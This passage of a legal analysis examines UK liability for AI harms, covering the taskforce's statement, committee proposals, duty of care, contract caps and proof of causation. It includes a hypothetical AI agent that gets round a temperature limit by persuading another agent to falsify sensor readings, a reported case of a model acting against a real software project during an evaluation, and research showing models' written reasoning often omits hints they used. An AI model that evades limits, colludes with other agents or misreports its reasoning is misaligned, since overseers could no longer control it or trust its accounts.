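The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and an independent regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The Bill would:

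- sort AI systems by risk and put heavier duties on the riskier ones
- ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions, and very powerful systems that could escape human control
- require approval before anyone supplies or deploys a system that poses a high risk to human rights
- make everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system carry out due diligence, according to their role
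- require organisations to disclose their use of AI that significantly affects people, and to explain it.

Most of this aims to prevent harm and would not necessarily compensate anyone. A regulator's fine normally goes to the government, not the victim. A new statutory duty does not always let an injured person sue, either. Since 2013, for example, injured workers have generally had to prove negligence, because Parliament removed most claims for breach of health and safety regulations alone.

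The Bill could still help claimants indirectly. A disclosure rule would deal with Lefley's objection. Due diligence would leave records that a claimant's lawyer could ask for, and these might show that a developer had tested a product badly or ignored a warning. The Bill would be more useful to APIL's clients, though, if it also set out who may sue and what they must prove.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose concern was safety and economic growth, reached a similar view. Its report of 18 November 2026 covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework. Liability takes up only about a page. Nearly all the other gaps concern preventing or detecting harm, such as the government's lack of power to inspect models before release or stop a dangerous one.

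The committee proposed five approaches that it thought would need to work together: targeted regulation, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights with remedies. The last two are relevant to injured people. The duty would go further than negligence if it applied without proof of carelessness, but how useful either approach would be to a claimant would depend on whether she could enforce it herself.

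### The government's position

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Rijo reports that no AI Bill had appeared by October 2026. A law limited to those models might still do nothing for a patient harmed by a small company's diagnostic tool.

Instead, ministers have left existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields. The human rights committee said that the government had taken important steps on some risks, particularly those to national security, but had focused mainly on growth. A new prime minister took office in the summer of 2026, and on 20 July the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, became a minister of state who attends Cabinet. This shows that the subject has gained importance, but not that the policy on liability has changed.

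The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond to the human rights committee, and seems to have missed the deadline. Three days later, campaign groups complained to the prime minister that they had seen no response. Open Rights Group posted their letter on 1 December in *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), without reporting any reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also says that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

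Governments often answer committees late, so the lack of a reply is not a rejection. The reply to the business committee is due in January 2027 on the usual two-month timetable. Until ministers decide otherwise, people harmed by AI have to rely on the law that the taskforce describes.

### Whether nobody might be liable

The Law Commission asked in its 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law whether an autonomous system could cause harm for which no person or company was liable. It also raised the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. The paper made no proposals for reform.

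The problem is clearest where software replaces an employee. Suppose a firm inspects roadside trees, and one of its inspectors carelessly passes a rotten tree as safe. The tree later falls on a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the firm for the inspector's negligence even if the firm recruited, trained and supervised the inspector properly. This is vicarious liability, and it requires a person who has committed a tort. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does.

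If the firm replaces its inspectors with software that reads drone photographs, and the software passes the same tree as safe, the cyclist has to find a human mistake, such as choosing a bad product or failing to test it. If the firm took every reasonable step, she may get nothing from the firm, even though she would have received full compensation for the same injury before the inspectors were replaced.

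Better software could even make this outcome more common. Suppose human inspectors carelessly pass twenty dangerous trees a year and the software passes five. The firm is plainly right to switch, which makes it hard to call the firm negligent. The people injured by those five trees might therefore all go without compensation.

The taskforce would answer that careful users are not the only possible defendants. According to Pinsent Masons, it thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That makes sense, since a developer who sells software to work unsupervised cannot easily say that somebody else should have been watching it. Whittaker adds an important exception for unforeseeable harm, but it may be narrow in practice. The developer of tree-inspection software may be unable to predict which tree the software will get wrong, but it can foresee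 that a dangerous tree the software misses might fall on someone.

But a developer isn't negligent just because harm was foreseeable, and a well-made product can still make rare mistakes. APIL feared a further "justice gap" if courts decide that behaviour a system has learned for itself breaks the link between the developer's choices and the harm. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the taskforce acknowledged in the draft that the law had never had to deal with autonomy except in humans.

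Giving software legal personality would let the cyclist sue it, but software owns nothing, so it could pay her only if the law required somebody to fund or insure it. Without such a rule, developers could use the new legal person to avoid liability and leave victims to sue an entity with no assets. Parliament would also have to decide whether the "person" was the underlying model, one firm's copy of it or each new version after an update.

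Compulsory insurance would provide most of the protection in any such scheme, and it does not require a new kind of legal person. Parliament could make the inspection firm insure against the software's mistakes and pay for the harm they cause, whether or not the firm had been careless. The cyclist would be at least as well protected, and she would have an identifiable company to sue.

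## Whether developers or the businesses using AI answer for harm

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses. Freshfields quotes it as seeing "no special difficulty" in a contract about AI.

A court can enforce a promise about an AI system without understanding the system. Suppose a seller guarantees a hospital that its scan-reading tool will find at least 95 per cent of the tumours in an agreed set of test scans, and the tool finds 91 per cent. On the January draft's reasoning, as HSF Kramer reports it, the seller has broken the contract however carefully it built the tool. The hospital must prove the loss the shortfall caused, but it need not show why the tool failed. The hospital's own carelessness may not reduce its damages either. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to reduce a customer's damages for carelessness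 when a builder had broken a strict contractual promise.

Writing about the January draft, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin said that AI vendors had been reluctant to offer detailed liability cover for what happens downstream, beyond basic protection such as indemnities for intellectual property claims over outputs. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that establishing which company controlled or influenced an output may be much harder than in an ordinary software dispute. A contract that only makes each company responsible for its own faults may therefore do little to settle who is liable.

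### The company in the middle

Suppose a small firm builds a claims-handling assistant on a laboratory's foundation model and sells it to an insurer. The firm agrees to cover the insurer's losses from faulty outputs up to £1 million, but the laboratory's standard terms with the firm cap the laboratory's liability at £100,000. The laboratory then carelessly changes the model, the assistant starts approving invalid claims, and the insurer pays out £1 million before anyone notices.

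The firm owes the insurer £1 million and can recover only £100,000 from the laboratory. It must pay the other £900,000 itself, for a fault it did not create and may have been unable to detect. If its own assets are £300,000, it will probably become insolvent. Because of a cap in a contract it never saw, the insurer will then get at most £400,000 and bear the remaining £600,000.

A&O Shearman calls this being in the "squeezed middle". The firm in the middle could have refused to promise the insurer more than £100,000, but then the insurer would have borne the £900,000. Contract law lets the companies agree who bears the loss, so bargaining power matters a good deal. Whittaker calls how these negotiations work in practice "a different issue" and refers readers to the Ada Lovelace Institute's report *Risky Business*.

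### Statutory limits on exclusion clauses

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 sets most of the limits on the parties' freedom. A business cannot exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude or cap its liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable, and most exclusions in a supplier's written standard terms must also be reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers stronger protection.

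The software case *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996) shows how the test of reasonableness might apply to the laboratory's cap. The council lost more than £1 million because it set its local tax too low after a supplier's software overcounted the population. The supplier's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, although it had £50 million of insurance. The trial judge held that the cap was unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

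But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld terms that limited a software supplier's liability to roughly the price of the system, although the customer was claiming about £5.5 million. The customer was an experienced business that had negotiated over the contract on equal terms. A small firm that accepted a laboratory's standard terms because it had no choice looks more like the council.

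However, the firm may not be able to use the Act. If the laboratory is in California, its terms may specify Californian law. Even if they specify English law, the Act's main controls do not apply when that clause is the only reason English law governs the contract.

The Act also does little to stop one business from making another pay for its own mistakes. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The hire terms required the customer to reimburse the company for such claims. The Court of Appeal enforced that requirement because the widow received her compensation whichever business paid. An AI developer could use a similar indemnity to make a hospital reimburse it for a patient's claim.

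The contract between a hospital and a developer may also limit or remove the hospital's right to ask the developer to contribute to the patient's damages, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech old law part 2*. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) therefore tells healthcare providers that robust indemnities in their purchasing contracts "will be crucial".

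### Who owes a duty of care along the chain

An injured person who has no contract with any of these companies must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care. Generally, the closer a company is to the particular use that went wrong, the easier this is to show. A radiologist owes the patient a duty whether or not she uses AI to read the scan. It is less clear whether the company that made the tool owes the patient one.

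In the taskforce's scan-reading example, as A&O Shearman reports it, the application developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. Most cases will probably depend on how easily a radiologist could detect the errors. If a radiologist of ordinary skill would notice that the tool had missed a tumour, the developer can reasonably rely on her to do so, but her review does not protect the patient from errors she would miss.

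The reasoning is close to that of *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the founding case of modern negligence law. The maker of a bottle of ginger beer owed a duty of care to the woman who drank it, partly because the bottle was opaque, so nobody could have inspected the contents before it reached her.

The taskforce relies on a Canadian decision, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), which Mandagere describes as an example of how liability can divide between a doctor and a supplier. After a breast implant ruptured inside a patient, the Supreme Court of Canada held the manufacturer liable because it had not adequately warned surgeons of that risk. A manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, but only if it tells the doctor what it knows. By analogy, the maker of a scan-reading tool that knows the tool performs badly on one type of scanner should tell the hospital.

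On this approach, liability should move towards developers as their tools improve. The radiologist keeps much of the responsibility when a tool makes crude mistakes, but if the tool is better than she is, its few mistakes will tend to be ones she cannot see. According to Clyde & Co, if she reasonably relied on the tool, the claim that she was careless fails, and the patient has to consider suing whoever developed or supplied it.

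Foundation model developers are less exposed to liability. The taskforce thinks that in most circumstances they are unlikely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their general-purpose models. It says these models have so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the harm. An application developer that turns a general-purpose model into a medical tool is also supposed to test it for that purpose, and the model's developer can usually expect it to do so.

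This may protect a laboratory less than it seems to, because it covers only claims over unforeseeable or untested uses. A laboratory that publishes its model's scores on medical examinations and advertises its hospital customers can hardly argue that medical use was unforeseeable. The application developer's testing is also a weaker defence if the laboratory changes the model afterwards, as in the insurer's case. Mandagere reads the statement as accepting that a foundation model developer may owe a duty if a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm.

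Mandagere connects this with *Raine v OpenAI*, an ongoing California case. The claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to Mr Raine's suicide by encouraging his suicidal thoughts and dissuading him from telling his parents about them. They say that OpenAI owed a duty to build in protections for vulnerable users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. The case will not bind an English court. It is also an imperfect test of foundation model developers' liability, because OpenAI built both the model and the product that Mr Raine used, so it could not argue that another company should have tested the model for conversations with vulnerable people.

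### Whether updates create a duty

The taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading*, the cryptocurrency case, to suggest that safety updates may help create a duty of care. That claim never came to trial, so no court decided whether the developers owed the alleged duties.

A&O Shearman argues that although taking steps to avoid harm could increase a developer's liability, staying silent is riskier. If a court finds a duty anyway, failing to fix a known fault could breach it. An unfixed fault is also more likely to hurt someone and lead to a claim.

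That is convincing for a company that sells a medical tool, which would probably owe a duty with or without updates, but less so for a volunteer who publishes a free model and initially owes no duty to anyone. She might reasonably worry that correcting one dangerous fault commits her to correcting the next. A court could avoid this by treating an update as evidence of a duty only where users have come to rely on further updates. A single correction would then not create a general obligation to maintain the software.

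### Losses that are only financial

English law makes it much harder to recover for lost money alone than for physical harm. The general rule is that a claimant cannot recover "pure economic loss" in negligence, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to her or damage to her property.

The standard illustration is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), in which contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped work at a factory that was melting metal. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. It refused a further £1,767 for the profit on metal the factory would have melted if the power had stayed on. The same careless act caused both losses of profit, but only the first came from damage to property. Without such a rule, a contractor who cut one cable could be liable to every business in a town.

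An exception applies where the defendant has assumed responsibility towards the claimant, as a financial adviser does towards her client. HSF Kramer's account of the January draft calls this a "special relationship". The draft's example of economic harm was a system that wrongly predicts a commodity's price, leading a company to make a losing trade. If the company bought the forecast from a supplier, their contract will probably govern the claim. A stranger who came across the same forecast and traded on it would usually have no claim against anyone.

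The rule matters a great deal for AI because so much of it is used for office work, where mistakes cost money without hurting anybody. The insurer that is still £600,000 short after the small firm's insolvency has no contract with the laboratory, so to recover the rest from the laboratory it would need to show that the laboratory had assumed responsibility towards it.

A business that loses money because of an AI system would find it difficult to sue the developer in negligence if the two have no contract with each other. In *Simaan General Contracting v Pilkington Glass* (1988), a building contractor's subcontractor bought glass panels from Pilkington that were the wrong colour. The Court of Appeal would not let the contractor sue Pilkington directly for its financial loss, because the companies had arranged their responsibilities through a chain of contracts and Pilkington had taken on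 none towards the contractor. An AI supply chain usually has the same structure, so a business that cannot recover its loss under its contracts will often be unable to recover it in negligence either.

### Misuse by bad actors

If a criminal uses an AI system to do harm, the obvious defendant is the criminal, who may be impossible to find or have no money. The taskforce thinks developers and deployers will generally not be liable in the criminal's place. Pinsent Masons quotes two exceptions: where the AI was "obviously dangerous", and where the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. Legal IT Insider omits both exceptions, reporting that neither the developer nor a professional is liable for misuse by an independent bad actor.

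The first exception is that someone who creates a source of danger may have to guard against what other people do with it. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a carter left two horses unattended in a busy street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. A policeman was injured stopping them, and the carter's employers had to compensate him. But the courts apply this principle narrowly. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a cyclist and killed her. Her husband's claim against the company failed.

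The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer who knows what harm a model could do if misused would be liable for releasing it without suitable safeguards. But it expects such cases to be rare, and the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will use the knives to commit crimes but is not liable when they do.

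A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with a knife, because misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021) as a sign that the courts are willing to consider ambitious claims of this kind. In that case, a worker in Bangladesh fell to his death while breaking up an old oil tanker, and his widow sued an English company involved in selling the ship for scrap. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the company owed him a duty of care because it had created a source of danger, knowing where the ship was likely to go and how dangerous the yards there were.

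The case gives claimants limited help. As in *Tulip Trading*, the court decided only that the claim was arguable. The company was also dealing with a single ship and knew its likely fate. An AI developer with 100 million users can be practically certain that a few of them will attempt fraud, but it seldom knows which, and a large knife manufacturer is in a similar position. A&O Shearman itself expects liability to be very rare, partly because English courts are reluctant to impose duties towards an indefinite class of people, and partly because most established developers have extensive safeguards and could argue that they took reasonable care.

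Models also differ from knives in how much control their makers keep, which may matter more to a court than the scale of the damage. A manufacturer loses control of a knife when it sells it, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can still refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. If it has seen a customer preparing an attack on a hospital and does nothing, it seems to fall within the taskforce's second exception. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives up most of that control, so it is more like the knife manufacturer. The claimant would then have to argue that releasing the model at all was careless.

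### What the AI does by itself

The taskforce takes a stricter view of harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. It considers the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives a more cautious version of the conclusion, that the developer or deployer "could be liable".

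The taskforce's sentence most sensibly means that a careless developer cannot escape liability just by saying that the AI made the decision. Freshfields reports it as part of the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the system's own decision breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Read alone, the sentence could suggest that someone is liable whenever an AI does something foreseeable, even if nobody was at fault, but it cannot mean this because negligence requires carelessness.

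The taskforce also conceded that courts may struggle with highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce means agents that receive a broad goal and carry out the steps with minimal human input, especially when several work together and behave in ways nobody intended.

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to cut the heating bill of an empty office building. On a freezing weekend the agent turns the boiler off, the pipes burst, and water ruins the stock of the shop next door. If the landlord failed to set a minimum temperature, or the developer never tested whether the agent would take dangerous shortcuts to save money, a court can identify a careless act. That the agent acted on its own is no excuse, because a building manager could easily have foreseen what it did.

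Now suppose the landlord did set a minimum temperature and the developer had tested the agent thoroughly. The agent gets round the limit by persuading another agent, which controls the sensors, to report that the building is warm. The shopkeeper's loss is the same, but it is much harder to say what either business should have done differently. Mandagere notes the drafters' view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the system would fail.

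The taskforce's two statements are therefore consistent, but the shopkeeper's position is weaker than "highly likely" suggests. Although an AI system's autonomy will rarely excuse a careless defendant, it may make carelessness much harder to find.

Much will also depend on how broadly a judge describes the "kind" of act. An act described as "damaging the building to save money" was foreseeable, but the same act described as "persuading another agent to falsify its temperature readings" probably was not. The courts have favoured the broader approach, at least when describing the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy who knocked one in was badly burned when it exploded. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them, even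 though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. If judges treat AI in the same way, unforeseeability will be a fairly weak defence, though the claimant will still have to identify a careless act.

A recent incident shows the limits of the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in October 2026 that a model had acted against a real software project during an evaluation that July. No harm resulted, so nobody could claim in negligence, which requires actual loss. But suppose the people who ran the project had spent £40,000 repairing it.

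Acts of that general kind were presumably foreseeable to an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, even if the exact steps were not. The maintainers would have to show that a careful tester would have contained the model better, or that a careful developer would have prevented the behaviour. Even then they might recover nothing, because the cost of their time could well count as pure economic loss, and it is not settled whether corrupting software counts as property damage. Even if liability seems "highly likely" under the taskforce's test for autonomous acts, the defendant could still owe no duty for the financial loss.

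### When the user is partly to blame

A liable developer may be able to reduce the damages by proving contributory negligence, but this defence cannot defeat the claim altogether. The taskforce's examples, as reported by Pinsent Masons, include a user who ignores the instructions or warnings that come with a system and one who fails to step in when errors first appear.

The taskforce expects the defence to succeed more often against businesses than against private users, but it can succeed against both. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the route-planning example, in which the known hazard is soft, tidal sands and the driver claims the cost of recovering her stuck car. If recovery costs £2,000 and the court finds the driver 60 per cent to blame, she gets £800.

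The driver must have a valid claim before a court can reduce her damages. If the car is undamaged, the £2,000 is arguably pure economic loss, and she would be better off suing under a contract with the company that supplied the route planner. Because she was reckless, a court might even find that the supplier did not cause the loss, and she would then get nothing.

Contributory negligence reduces damages only if the claimant herself was at fault. If a hospital ignores a developer's warnings and a patient is injured, the hospital's fault does not reduce her damages. If the hospital and the developer are both liable for the injury, she can recover the full sum from either, and they then divide it between themselves. If the sum is £500,000 and the court finds the developer 70 per cent responsible, a hospital that has paid in full can recover £350,000 from the developer, unless it has given up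 that right by contract.

### Whether developers can pass liability to weaker businesses

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. It believes responsibility for preventing harm should lie with "those who are best able to do so".

The principle is attractive, but it does not always place responsibility on the developer. The landlord who gave an agent control of the boiler was best placed to set a minimum temperature. The maker of a scan-reading tool is best placed to discover errors that radiologists cannot see. In the insurer's case, the laboratory was best placed to check its own change to the model, yet under the contracts it bore only £100,000 of a £1 million loss. The committee has this sort of result in mind, and the taskforce's analysis does not rule it out.

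The committee understates the protection that deployers already have. *St Albans* shows that an English court can strike out a liability cap a powerful supplier has imposed on a weaker customer. Deployers are also not always the weaker party, since a national bank or a large hospital group can negotiate terms that a small software company cannot. These contracts also do not remove any claim a patient has against the developer.

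The disagreement is partly about facts that legal analysis cannot supply. A good sample of contracts between AI suppliers and their customers would show how the liability caps compare with customers' potential losses, whether small businesses ever get them changed, and how many contracts choose foreign law. If most caps are generous or negotiable, the committee's case for intervening in these contracts is weak.

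If liability caps are low and fixed, a ruling that such a cap is unreasonable would help many deployers, but only those whose contracts are subject to the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Parliament would have to change the law to help the rest. The most direct way would be to apply the Act's reasonableness test to AI supplied to businesses in the UK, whatever law the parties chose for the contract. That would be a much smaller reform than the committee's AI Bill, and large companies would remain free to bargain over risk as they do now.

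## How a claimant can prove that an AI system caused the loss

A claimant who shows that a company owed her a duty of care and was careless must still prove that the carelessness caused her loss. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce recognises that proving this is likely to be one of the hardest and most heavily litigated issues in AI disputes.

It is easy to run three questions together here:

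- why the system produced the output it did
- whether the loss would have happened anyway without the defendant's breach (factual causation)
- whether the law treats the breach as the cause, or some later event took its place (legal causation)

A claimant has to prove factual and legal causation. She needs to explain the output only if she cannot prove them without doing so.

The taskforce says that in many cases an AI tool's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. Suppose a hospital's rules require a radiologist to check every scan that its AI tool marks as clear, but nobody checks a scan on which the tool has missed a tumour. Even the developer may be unable to say why the tool missed it. But the hospital's breach was the missing check, so the court needs to know whether a radiologist would have seen the tumour, and another radiologist can look at the scan and give an opinion.

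Opacity makes causation harder to prove when the breach is in how the system was developed. Suppose instead that the developer carelessly trained the tool on images from only one make of scanner. The court then has to know how a properly trained tool would have read the patient's scan, and nobody may ever have built one. Enyo Law distinguishes cases where the evidence of what would have happened is missing from cases where it is conceptually impossible to say. A court can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them, but it needs another solution if no record could have answered the question.

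Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, a 2018 paper on American law, that intent and causation were the legal doctrines most likely to fail when courts applied them to AI, because lawyers had built them around human conduct. In its draft, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce describes the difficulties as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. That is plainly right about the missing check, but less obviously right about the training data.

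### The but-for test

The standard illustration of this test is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969). Three nightwatchmen went to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent them away without seeing them. One died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The hospital had been careless, but his widow's claim failed because he would have died even if the doctor had treated him properly.

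The Supreme Court still applies the test strictly. In *Davies v Bridgend* (2024), which LawTeacher's *Case Summaries* outlines, Japanese knotweed had spread from a council's land and reduced the value of a neighbour's house. The council breached its duty from 2013 to 2018, but the house had already lost value by then, so the neighbour recovered nothing. A developer that carelessly released an update would have a similar defence if the previous version already made the same mistake.

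A claimant has to identify the breach precisely. Saying that the AI got it wrong is not enough, because the court has to consider what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as if someone had carried out a check or given a warning, or if the developer had run a test before release. The narrower the change, the easier it usually is to say what would have happened.

### Rerunning the system

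The taskforce expects expert witnesses to use experiments to fill some of the gaps in the evidence. A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails (limits on what a system can do). With AI, an expert can sometimes rerun the events with one thing changed, which is rarely possible after a car crash or an operation.

Suppose a landlord doesn't set a minimum temperature for the AI agent that controls his heating. The agent turns off the boiler on a freezing weekend, the pipes freeze, and a shopkeeper's stock is ruined. An expert could test the same agent on 1,000 simulated weekends with the same instructions and 1,000 with a minimum temperature added. If the pipes freeze in 900 of the first set and 30 of the second, the missing limit very probably caused the damage. The shopkeeper doesn't need anyone to explain why the agent turned off the boiler to show this.

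English courts have no leading case on this kind of experiment. The closest large case about faulty software is *Bates v Post Office* (2019), in which hundreds of people who ran local post offices said that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had shown shortfalls that did not exist. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. The evidence included expert analysis and a log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. Horizon followed fixed rules, so an expert with the right records could in principle trace an error through it, which is much harder with a neural network. But the case still shows that a claimant may need internal records from a defendant that insists its system works.

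Research on AI models suggests that rerunning a system is a more promising source of evidence than trying to explain its output. A model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into test questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Examining a model's internal workings helps only sometimes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps that led a model to its answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

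Exact reruns also have problems, some of which engineers can solve. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness in its word choice switched off, and still got 80 different answers. The arithmetic varied slightly with the number of requests the server was handling at once. Changing the software to prevent this made all 1,000 answers identical. An expert can therefore replay an output exactly if the company running the model has prepared for this and kept the same version, the input and the settings. If the company has retired the model, an expert may have only a newer one to test, and the defendant will say that the results prove nothing about the old one.

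Causation is harder to prove for the badly trained scan-reading tool, because the expert has to build the tool that the developer should have built, and there is no single correct version. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in their random starting points. The models did equally well on the standard test of eye photographs but differed on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. An honest expert would therefore have to train several tools and report how many found the tumour. If eight out of ten did, the patient would have decent evidence, but somebody would have to pay for the experiment.

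### What an error rate can prove

Sometimes the claimant has only statistical evidence. Suppose a developer releases an update to a scan-reading tool, and the update has a fault that proper testing would have revealed. Before the update, the tool missed 10 of every 100 tumours, and now it misses 15. A patient whose tumour the updated tool missed sues the developer.

On those figures, 10 of the 15 misses would have happened anyway and the fault caused the other 5. The chance that the fault caused the miss in this patient's case is 5/15, or 33 per cent. She needs more than 50 per cent, so her claim fails if she has no other evidence. If the fault had raised the misses from 10 to 25, the chance would be 15/25, or 60 per cent, and she could succeed.

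The general formula is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the error rate with the fault divided by the rate without it. In the patient's case, RR is 1.5, which gives 0.5/1.5, or one third. With 25 misses, RR is 2.5, which gives 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. The result exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2, so lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test.

The formula determined the outcome of *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), in which women who had suffered blood clots sued the makers of newer contraceptive pills. They had to show that these pills at least doubled the risk compared with older ones. The judge found that the newer pills carried about 1.7 times the risk, which gives a 41 per cent chance that the newer pill caused any one woman's clot, so the claims failed. In *Novartis Grimsby v Cookson* (2007), a former smoker with bladder cancer won because chemicals at work accounted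 for at least 70 per cent of his risk.

*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) is the leading authority on how much weight courts give such figures. Enid Costello had worked in the offices of a factory contaminated with asbestos dust, and later died of mesothelioma. Her exposure there had raised her risk by only 18 per cent above the background level, so the formula gives a 15 per cent chance that it caused her illness. Her daughter still won, because the Supreme Court applied the special rule for mesothelioma from *Fairchild* and refused to require proof that the exposure had doubled her risk.

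The judges disagreed about using statistics in other cases. Lord Phillips thought that statistics could prove causation if the underlying research was sound enough. Lord Rodger objected that a figure for a group does not by itself prove what happened to one member of it, and other judges were also wary. English courts therefore accept statistics as evidence, but a claimant who has a ratio of 2.1 and no evidence specific to her own case is likely to face a challenge on causation.

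The formula also assumes that the fault only added errors, which may be false for AI. An update can cure some errors and introduce others. Suppose the faulty version finds 8 of the 10 tumours that the old one missed, but misses 13 that the old one found. It still misses 15 in total, but the fault accounts for 13 of them, or 87 per cent, so the formula's 33 per cent is a minimum. The obvious way to settle the matter is to run the patient's own scan through the old version, whereas no such test could show what would have happened to Mrs Costello without the factory.

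The but-for test gives odd results when a system's answers vary at random. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to the same question 10 times in 100 when it works properly, and 15 times in 100 with a fault. A user who received a dangerous answer from the faulty version could argue that she meets the test because the proper version would have given her a safe answer 90 per cent of the time. But by that reasoning she would also meet it if the fault had made no difference to the error rate, because any fresh attempt would probably have produced a safe answer.

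The nearest English case is *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon failed to warn a patient of a complication that had a 1 or 2 per cent chance of occurring, and it occurred. If he had warned her, she would have postponed the operation. The risk would have been the same on another day, but she would probably have been unharmed. The House of Lords found for her by three to two, but the majority accepted that they were departing from ordinary principles to protect a patient's right to decide. A developer would argue that the decision should not be extended, and that only the extra five errors count against the developer. I expect most judges would agree.

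A patient must prove both that the fault caused the missed diagnosis and that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in referring a man with cancer cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. He lost because he would probably have died within ten years even with a prompt referral, and the House of Lords would not compensate him for the lost chance.

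### When the defendant kept no records

An expert cannot rerun a system on the original input if nobody saved it. If that was the defendant's fault, the taskforce thinks a court may help the claimant, and it relies on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). Mr Keefe had worked on the company's ships and lost some of his hearing. The company should have measured the noise but never did. The Court of Appeal found for the claimant. It said that when a defendant's breach of duty has made proof difficult, a judge should treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

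Mandagere gives two of the taskforce's examples involving AI. An application developer may have failed to make sure its product recorded certain inputs, or a professional may have failed to write down why she thought an output was reliable. In the patient's case, if the developer should have logged which version read her scan but didn't, the court might accept her expert's view that the faulty version read it.

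This is a way of weighing evidence, and the claimant still has to prove her case. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing* (2019), another claim for lost hearing, the employer could not produce old noise surveys of its factory. The Court of Appeal held that this did not entitle the worker to win, and restored the trial judge's decision against him, which rested on other evidence. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026), a guide for start-ups to the January draft, goes too far when it warns that courts "might assume the worst" about a company that cannot explain what happened. A company that kept proper logs but cannot explain its neural network has not withheld anything.

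There must also have been a duty to keep the record. A developer that deletes users' conversations after 30 days may be following a sensible privacy policy, since data protection law limits how long a company may store personal data. A patient whose doctors discover a missed tumour two years later could find that all the records have been legitimately deleted. Enyo Law advises lawyers to think early about preserving audit logs, test documents and model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models). A claimant's solicitor can ask a company to keep such material, but only once the claimant knows she has been harmed.

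### Material contribution to damage

The legal statement includes a looser test, added after the consultation, under which a claimant may only need to show that the defendant's breach materially contributed to the harm.

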